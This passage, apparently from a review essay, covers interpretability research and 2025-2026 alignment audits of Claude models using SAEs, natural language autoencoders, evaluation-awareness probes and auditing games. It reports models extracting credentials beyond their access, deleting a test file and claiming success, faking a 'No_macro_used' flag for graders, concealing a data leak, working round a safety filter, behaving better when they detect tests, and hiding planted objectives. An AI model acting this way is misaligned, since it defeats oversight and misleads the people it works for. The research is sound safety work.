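where c⁻¹ undoes c, and tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when c = ab. In the network they studied most closely, two such scores explained 84.8 percent of the variation in the output. Removing the rest of the output did not make the predictions worse.

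Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. They concluded that the neurons detect which sets of permutations, called cosets, contain the answer. For example, one coset contains the 24 permutations that put object 1 in position 5. There are 25 cosets of this kind, one for each pairing of an object with a position, and knowing which of them contain a permutation is enough to identify it.

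Most of the earlier evidence fits both accounts. For the 4 by 4 matrices that represent these permutations, the trace in the formula is one less than the number of positions where ab and c agree. A network that only counts matching positions would therefore produce the same pattern of scores without multiplying matrices.

Stander and colleagues needed an experiment that could distinguish their account from the matrix account. In their account, a neuron's input is zero when the answer belongs to the neuron's coset and positive or negative otherwise. The network normally sets negative inputs to zero, which loses the difference between the two. When they made the network use absolute values instead, its predictions improved, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

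Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then found structure that both teams had missed. The matrices matter, but they act by shuffling a small set of learned vectors. To test this explanation, Wu and colleagues used it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network without trying every input. They could guarantee at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks they trained on this group, about three times faster than by checking every input. They could not get useful guarantees from the earlier explanations alone.

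Lan and colleagues open their paper with this case and write that the third study, by Wu and colleagues, reconciled the first two. Wu and colleagues describe their work more modestly, as a step towards unifying them. More than half of the networks they studied still lack such a guarantee.

Each team trained its own networks, so the conflicting findings come from different models. But differences between training runs are unlikely to explain the conflict, since Stander and colleagues found coset patterns in over 99 percent of the neurons in 228 networks.

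A more recent result suggests which part of these accounts will last. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) calculated from the multiplication table alone which part of the space of possible embeddings such a network should end up using. For permutations of five objects, it should use one of two subspaces, each with 16 of the 120 available dimensions. Restricting new networks to one of these from the start cut the median time to generalise from 64,050 training steps to 150.

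Chughtai and colleagues had already found these 16 dimensions in 2023, plus one for whether a permutation is odd or even. Later work kept the subspace but changed the account of the computation, much as Worrall would expect. The subspace is also close to unique, but we can know it without knowing which algorithm the network runs inside it, so identifiability can depend on the level of description.

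### Whether other people can reproduce the results

We can check whether someone else gets the same result from the same code before asking whether a finding has been interpreted correctly. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI agent to check this for 30 interpretability projects, 20 produced by AI agents and ten by people. More than 90 percent failed at least one reproducibility check.

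That figure sounds worse than it is. The checks include whether each block of code runs, whether any block repeats another, and whether someone can restore the software environment. A project with an 80 percent chance of passing each of 11 independent checks would have a 91 percent chance of failing at least one. Bai and colleagues also ran the agent three times and counted a check as failed if it failed in any run.

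The human-written projects passed 78.9 percent of all checks on average, compared with about 75 percent for those made by agents. Problems in the human-written projects included missing code for published experiments and a file that would not open. None of the agents' projects reported statistical uncertainty adequately, compared with 60 percent of the human-written ones. One agent concluded that its circuit for the indirect object task was strongly supported, although the circuit recovered −4.2 percent of the model's performance.

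The study is better evidence about the state of research code than about how many conclusions are false. It covers only ten human-written projects, with one human reviewer each, so it can't provide a reliable rate for the field. Still, the checking agent found 67 of the reviewers' 87 problems and 51 that they had missed, so reading a paper is not enough to catch this kind of error.

### Proposed standards

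Some remedies only require researchers to report choices they already make. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared circuits from different versions of a transformer that predicts steps in logical proofs. The circuits seemed to share many attention heads when the software always broke ties between equally scored heads in the same way, but the overlap fell sharply when it broke ties at random. For example, if the same 50 heads tied in both versions and the software kept the ten lowest-numbered ones, two unrelated circuits would contain the same ten heads. Sheng and Fu want researchers to state which kind of circuit they extracted and how they compared it with others.

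*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says researchers should specify the behaviour and the kinds of explanation they considered, report how badly the best explanation fits, estimate the uncertainty, and compare the result with random networks. If several explanations fit equally well, they should report all of them. A list of 45,543 explanations would be useless to most readers, so a description of what the explanations have in common would be more practical. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses, from these requirements.

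Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, hold up in repeated tests, and predict failures in advance. They imagine a neuron that seems to make a translation model assume that doctors are men. If every doctor in the test data is a man, the neuron might be responding to doctors or to men, and researchers would need different data to tell which.

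Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms of published work, and gradually agree on guidelines. One objection is that a method only needs to succeed in practice, for example by steering a model well. They reply that someone still has to define "well" and check that the test resembles real use. Another objection is that fixed rules would hold back a young field, so they suggest minimal guidelines that anyone can challenge. They concede that the platform depends on active users, which it does not yet have.

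Checklists can also create false confidence. The 2022 study of Othello-GPT included an untrained control, repeated runs and interventions, so it would have met most of these standards, but it still reached the wrong conclusion about how the model represents the board. The researchers chose the wrong labels, and they could not have learned which ones to try from any reporting standard.

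## Audits of current models, 2025 to 2026: what is concluded from internal evidence and how well the tools perform

AI companies now use some of these tools in alignment audits, which look for hidden or unwanted aims and behaviour in a model. The companies publish the findings in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The most detailed accounts of internal evidence come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published on April 7, has about 30 pages on the model's internals.

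Outsiders can't repeat this work because Anthropic doesn't release the weights. The models also change quickly. Anthropic ran these analyses on several early versions of Mythos Preview and warned that the final version might behave differently, and by November it had published three successors. Researchers needed years of work on unchanged weights to correct the accounts of Othello-GPT and GPT-2 small.

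### Features active during rule-breaking

Anthropic trained an SAE on one layer of Mythos Preview, about two-thirds through the model. It chose features in advance for concepts such as deception, cheating on tasks and distress, and recorded how strongly each was active in transcripts sampled from training. It flagged a transcript if a feature's maximum activation was above the 99th percentile of a comparison set. A Claude model then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups where, for example, Mythos Preview was only reading about deception. Staff reviewed the most worrying groups.

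About 1 percent of the comparison transcripts exceed each threshold by definition, so the number of flags doesn't show how common misconduct is, but the method gives reviewers a shorter list to read. In one flagged episode, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria that would be used to score its work. In another, the model had to delete some files, but a bug in the training task left it without a deletion tool. It emptied the files instead, and a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it planned this.

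The card illustrates these labels with the texts that activate each feature most strongly and the words the feature makes more likely. In the experiments on InceptionV1, people who could recognise the photographs that activated a neuron most strongly often couldn't predict its response to less extreme ones. This is less of a problem here because the flagged transcripts also produce activations at the top of each feature's range. But even a correct label may not show how a feature affects the model's behaviour.

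Anthropic found a clear example of this in a session where Mythos Preview had to submit a signed code change but lacked the credentials. When the user insisted that it had done this before, the model searched for access tokens and finally tried to extract them from another program's memory. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active at several points. Anthropic reran the session while steering the model, which means adding or subtracting a chosen direction in the residual stream at every token.

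| Change to the "unsafe and risky code" feature | Search for credentials | What the model did instead |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthened | Less frequent | Stopped, called the task unsafe and refused |
| Weakened | Less frequent | Tried to do the task by ordinary means |

In some other sessions, strengthening the feature moderately made the misconduct more frequent, and refusals replaced it only at higher strengths. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and disapproval of it. It cites as evidence that the ten emotion directions most similar to the feature are all negative, though even the three closest have a cosine similarity of only 0.13 (identical directions would have 1). Someone who knew only the feature's label could not have predicted the effect of changing it.

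The results on emotions are stronger because two kinds of evidence agree. Anthropic derived directions for emotions from the model's activations on stories about characters who feel them. It then reran real coding sessions from just before the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. Adding the "peaceful" or "relaxed" direction made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Directions for frustration, paranoia and traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" had the opposite effect. In sessions without steering, the directions for positive emotions were also more active before destructive actions than before harmless ones.

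Anthropic had not expected calm to make the model more destructive, so it probably did not find this pattern by looking for confirmation. However, it tested many directions and reported the three groups with reliable effects. It also ran the experiments on an earlier version of the model that took destructive actions more often.

### Turning activations into text

An SAE can describe an activation only in terms of the features in its dictionary, and different SAEs can divide the same activations differently, as the work on GPT-2 small showed. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) use sentences instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a pair of language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the activation verbalizer, receives an activation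 h and writes a short text z. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The score is the share of variance explained, which is 0 for a reconstructor that always produces the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. If always answering with the average gives a mean squared error of 10, and the NLA's error is 3, the NLA explains 70 percent of the variance.

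This objective does not require the text to be readable, or even true. Without preparation, the verbalizer produces nonsense because it has never received such an activation as input. The team therefore first trains both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. After this step, the reconstructions explain about 30 to 40 percent of the variance. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for texts that lead to better reconstructions and penalizes it for drifting too far from ordinary language. The finished NLAs explain 60 to 80 percent of the variance.

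NLA explanations sometimes contain false details. For example, if a passage mentions a historical dynasty, the explanation may name a king who does not appear in it. The training objective may be one reason, because the verbalizer is rewarded for a false detail if it helps the reconstructor produce an activation typical of texts about that dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears at several neighbouring tokens. They found this using claims about the text, which can be checked, and it may be less reliable for claims about what the model suspects or intends. Neighbouring activations can also share the same misleading information, so repeated claims are not independent confirmations.

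The best evidence for NLAs comes from predictions that the team could check in other ways. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations suggested that the model had picked up on weak cues and treated the user as a native speaker of that language. This led the team to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. In five transcripts where the model switched languages, the explanations referred to the target language before the model produced any words in it.

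The team also edited explanations to change what the model did. When given a couplet to complete about a man who grabs a carrot, Opus 4.6 ends it with "rabbit", and the explanation of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the explanation and converted both versions back into activations. Adding the difference between the two to the model's own activation produced the new rhyme about half the time. So the explanation had captured something that affects the rhyme, although some of the new endings were odd.

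A verbalizer is also a very powerful probe. The two-layer probes for Othello-GPT could compute a disc's colour from two stored facts even though the network had no direct use for the colour. A verbalizer is a whole language model, so it can infer far more from an activation than the model under study may have inferred. This matters most for suspicions that the model never puts into words.

### Signs that a model recognises a test

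A model that recognises a test might behave well only because it is being tested. Developers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and call it unverbalized when signs of it appear in the activations but not in the model's answer or written reasoning. "Awareness" here means a pattern of information, without any claim about consciousness.

Anthropic measured it in Mythos Preview using transcripts from automated audits, in which another model plays the user in staged situations. Anthropic first removed transcripts whose scenario or instructions mentioned a test. It then applied the verbalizer at the start of each Mythos Preview reply and graded whether the resulting text described the situation as a test.

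| Signs of evaluation awareness | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Ambiguous | 9.4% |
| Present, and usually unverbalized | 7.6% |

As a control, Anthropic examined about 2,700 replies from 465 coding sessions by its own staff. Seven replies, roughly 0.3 percent, showed signs in the activations, and none showed them in words. Anthropic notes that the rate might be higher in real situations with higher stakes, which these sessions may not represent.

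The control shows that the verbalizer doesn't mention tests everywhere. It is weaker evidence that the model itself treated the staged situations as tests, because they also look more like tests to any reader. In one, the model is a shopping assistant for an illegal marketplace and a customer asks it to buy weapons-grade uranium. If an activation contains a summary of this conversation, the verbalizer might infer from the summary alone that the conversation was staged. A useful baseline would be to give a language model the same conversations without the activations and count how many it labels as tests, much as Garg measured how much of the Othello board a classifier could predict from the moves alone.

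Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied how realistic the situations were. More realistic versions produced fewer signs of evaluation awareness, as expected if the NLA tracks the model's suspicions. But the verbalizer's own guesses would also become less frequent with more realism, so this test can't separate the two explanations.

Anthropic also built a linear probe by subtracting the model's average activation on ordinary prompts from its average on versions of those prompts that described the situation as a test. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. Anthropic was more confident about conversations flagged by both, and published four of them. But if the verbalizer flags 7 percent of replies and an unrelated probe flags 5 percent, both will flag about 35 replies in every 10,000 by chance. The four examples would be better evidence if Anthropic had reported how far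 the actual overlap exceeded the overlap expected by chance.

Anthropic got more direct evidence about behaviour by intervening on an early version of the model. It derived three directions, one each for recognising a test, being monitored and behaving differently when observed, then subtracted each from the model and repeated the audits. The model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. Most of the increase was in helping users with harmful requests. The effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Even with the directions subtracted, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

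Control directions, taken from pairs of sentences such as a train arriving and a train leaving, had smaller effects or no statistically significant ones, so damage from steering alone does not explain the result. But the direction for being monitored could also carry general caution, and subtracting that would make the model more willing to help with harmful requests, whether or not it suspected a test. The patching experiments on GPT-2 small are another reason for care, because an intervention can work through a pathway that ordinary inputs never use.

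### When two tools disagree

Some findings concern attempts to deceive whoever grades the model's work. During training, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros. It used them anyway, and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true at the top of its script. Anthropic's verbalizer described this as a trick to mislead automatic checks, though the model never mentioned a grader. That description seems right, but a person reading the script would probably reach the same conclusion.

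In another task, the model had to fix five failing tests without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer referred to grading at about 10 percent of the tokens. The SAE had active features for knowingly breaking rules, but none for grading. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suggested that the SAE might be too small to have learned the relevant feature. This is plausible, but the verbalizer could also have been picking up a sentence in the task's instructions, which told the model that most of its reward depended on the failing tests. Anthropic did not test whether the information about grading affected the model's behavior.

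In another case, Anthropic had told an early version of the model not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, the model wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted this answer without disclosing the leak and widened its stated margin of error to look less suspicious. Anthropic concluded that the leak was accidental because no worrying SAE features were active when the model wrote the search.

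The lack of relevant active features in the SAE is more informative in this case, because features for cheating became strongly active once the answer appeared, so the dictionary did contain such features. But it might still lack one for planning a search that would reveal the answer. Anthropic treated the lack of active features as evidence about the model in one case and as a fault in the tool in the other, which shows how much these findings depend on judgement. Both choices are reasonable, but it would be more convincing to decide in advance which features should be active if the hypothesis is true.

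### Later models and other developers

Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 similarly reports internal evidence that the model recognises some of its reckless actions as transgressive while it performs them. It also reports significant rates of test recognition, which the model doesn't always voice. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic used a different measure, in which an investigator model with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Claude Opus 5.

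We can't compare the 43 percent with the 7.6 percent for Mythos Preview, because the first is a share of whole transcripts and the second is a share of single replies. If each reply had an independent 7.6 percent chance of showing signs, about 55 percent of ten-reply transcripts would contain at least one such reply. The criteria also differ, because a score of 6 or more requires the internal evidence to be connected to something the model chose to do.

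That connection is the judge's interpretation, not an experimental result. Cheema argues that Anthropic says little about how, or how much, recognising a test changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. For an audit, this matters more than how often the model recognises tests. A model that recognises every test but always behaves the same way is safer than one that recognises a tenth of them and behaves well only in those.

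An outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of attempts, but in 7 percent when the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 percent. Peralice calls the work tentative, and chose this line because it had seemed the most telling in earlier tests. An explicit announcement may also affect a model differently from its own suspicion.

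Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other* describes a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which reasoning about being evaluated reduced a model's covert actions. The essay contrasts this with work by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, in which Gemini took more unethical actions when it treated an artificial situation as a puzzle or a hacking contest, and in one case reasoned that the "solution" was blackmail. An auditor who finds signs that a model recognised a test therefore can't assume that the test made the model look better than it is.

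The quoted example comes from Gemini's written reasoning, not its activations. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and government institutes have published little about the internals of released models that is as detailed as Anthropic's findings. Government institutes do test such models. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists work by the UK's AI Security Institute among the contents of the Mythos 5.2 card, separately from the analysis of internals.

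Internal evidence is likely to become more important if written reasoning becomes less reliable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, rates the model among the most capable the company has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. It also raises its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributes this change to recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which were failures in observable behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation of its assessment the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

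### Games with a known answer

None of these cards can show how often the tools are right, because nobody knows what the model actually suspects. Auditing games avoid this problem because researchers train the model to have a property they already know. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The model had learned about these flaws from invented documents, and it hid its aim when asked.

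Four teams, none of which knew the aim, then investigated the model:

| Teams | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Model's weights and training data | All found the aim |
| One | Prompts and answers only | Did not find it |

The result shows that a blind audit can succeed. It doesn't show that the three successful teams succeeded because of interpretability, since they also had the training data, which contained the documents about reward models. Four teams is also a very small sample. If one of them was bound to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without access.

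Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited this model again, using AI agents instead of human teams. Agents with an NLA were better at finding the root cause of the model's behaviour than agents with other tools, and they could succeed without the training data. Because the root cause was already known, this result is better evidence for NLAs than any of the unvoiced suspicions in a system card. But the test covers only one planted aim, and developers of a new tool can know about it before they start.

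The benchmark AuditBench, published in 2026, contains 56 models and covers 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. The models don't reveal their hidden behaviour when asked directly. An AI agent investigates each model with a given set of tools, and a tool's score depends on how much it helps the agent find the behaviour.

Tools that generate varied prompts and collect the model's answers did best overall. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but less. Several tools performed well when researchers tested them separately, yet did not make the agent more successful. This can happen when, for example, a tool lists 50 concepts that are active in a model and one of them is the hidden loyalty. A test that checks whether the right concept is on the list counts this as a success, but an agent has to notice that concept among 49 others,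 form a hypothesis and know how to test it. It may pursue a more dramatic item on the list instead, or spend so long reading the output that it asks the model fewer questions.

Accuracy figures for probes and SAEs describe how much information a tool extracts, but an audit's success depends on whether the investigator reaches the right conclusion. The gap between extracting information and interpreting it correctly may shrink as investigating agents improve, so it partly reflects the abilities of agents in early 2026.

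### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested the tools on odd behaviour that models already have, with nothing planted. Their system, CHIVE, samples 30 responses to each prompt, and an investigating model flags anything unexpected. An agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, samples new responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, the model wrote a faulty function for generating random numbers. The proposed explanation was that the names of the function's inputs had misled it. If so, renaming the inputs should remove the error.

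The explanations may be wrong, so the team didn't use them as the standard. It used only the measured effects of the edits. A second agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the original transcript and one proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also consult the target model's activations up to five times, with one of three tools:

- an SAE;
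- an NLA;
- an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations.

None of the tools improved the predictions. Agents that read only the transcript did as well as those with access to the activations. This held for two target models and three families of predicting agents, even after the team varied the settings and tried to get the agents to use the tools better.

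The agents did use the tools' output. In the random-number case, the NLA described the model as probably generating a number between a minimum and a maximum, which helped the agent identify the misleading names. But other outputs missed the relevant information or misled the agent. Most of them mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, which were usually already visible in the transcript. Almost none stated that one caused the other, so the agent had to guess the causal link from thousands of words of loosely related description.

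Karvonen and colleagues chose these tools because each had helped agents in earlier games with specially trained models. One possible explanation for the difference is that planted behaviours are easier to read from activations than natural ones. Another is that the agent in the games has to discover what a model is hiding, while in CHIVE it already knows the behaviour and has to judge a cause. An NLA could be good at suggesting hypotheses and poor at choosing between them.

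The researchers, three of whom work at Anthropic, also discuss what this means for the company's system cards. They say the behaviours they studied are mostly simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story, while a card may describe a model writing code to fool a grader. A complicated plan might leave clearer traces. They also note that many findings in the cards are about what the model believed, not what would have changed its behaviour.

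But such findings often depend on an unstated prediction. In one session, a safety filter blocked Mythos Preview from putting a dangerous setting into a script. The model agreed that the filter was right, then tried to leave a place where the user could add the setting later. Features for secrecy and policy violations were active, but the verbalizer described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the model knew it was getting around a check but didn't consider this wrong. Karvonen and colleagues observe that this conclusion is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it considered the workaround illegitimate.

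A researcher could test this by adding an instruction that forbids such workarounds and rerunning the session many times. If the model usually complied, that would support the reassuring interpretation. If it carried on, the verbalizer's description would matter much less. The model did write a clean script after the filter also caught the workaround, but a second block differs from an instruction because it also makes success less likely.

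Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims from these tools as suggestive until an experiment confirms them. They also want system cards to separate what a reader can see in the transcript from what only the tools revealed. Most of the published cases don't include that comparison. Adding it would probably leave the finding about Russian answers largely intact, because the NLA led investigators to a fault in the training data that they had not identified from the transcripts alone. It might remove much of the apparent evidence from the "No_macro_used" case.

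As an alternative to tools that read activations, the same team used the results of its edits to train two models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers. Both then became much better at predicting whether removing a misleading hint would change their answer, a task they had not practised. This method doesn't explain the mechanism, but its predictions are easy to check.

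### How planted behaviours differ from natural ones

A planted behaviour usually comes from a short period of extra training with one purpose, so the relevant information may be unusually concentrated in the model's activations, especially if the training data repeats the same idea many times. In AuditBench, success depended heavily on the method used to plant the behaviour. Models that had learned it from invented documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations, and stronger training against confessing made audits harder. A tool's success rate on such models therefore partly reflects how they were trained.

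Planted behaviours also suit model diffing, which compares a model with an earlier version of itself. If the two versions differ only in a secret loyalty, almost any large difference between them is a clue, but training a commercial model changes thousands of things at once. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its base model, which had only been trained to predict text. It gave both models the beginnings of transcripts in which Mythos Preview had misbehaved, and measured how often each went on to misbehave in the same way. Cheating on tasks and acting beyond the user's wishes had increased most during the later training, while deception and destructive actions had decreased modestly.

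Anthropic then tried to attribute these changes to particular features and mostly failed. A feature's effect on behaviour often changed during training, so a rise in its activation didn't have a stable meaning. Sometimes a plain text search of the training data identified the cause more clearly, because it found examples that had rewarded very similar actions. This search required access to the training data, which the successful teams in the 2025 game also had.

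The games also differ from real audits in that every AuditBench model has something to find, as did the model in the 2025 game. An auditor of a new commercial model doesn't know whether it has a hidden aim. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models have one, and a method detects 80 percent of them but also raises a false alarm for 20 percent of the rest. It will flag 40 models correctly and 190 wrongly, so only about 17 percent of its alarms will be right. A benchmark in which every model has a hidden aim can measure the detection rate but not the false alarm rate.
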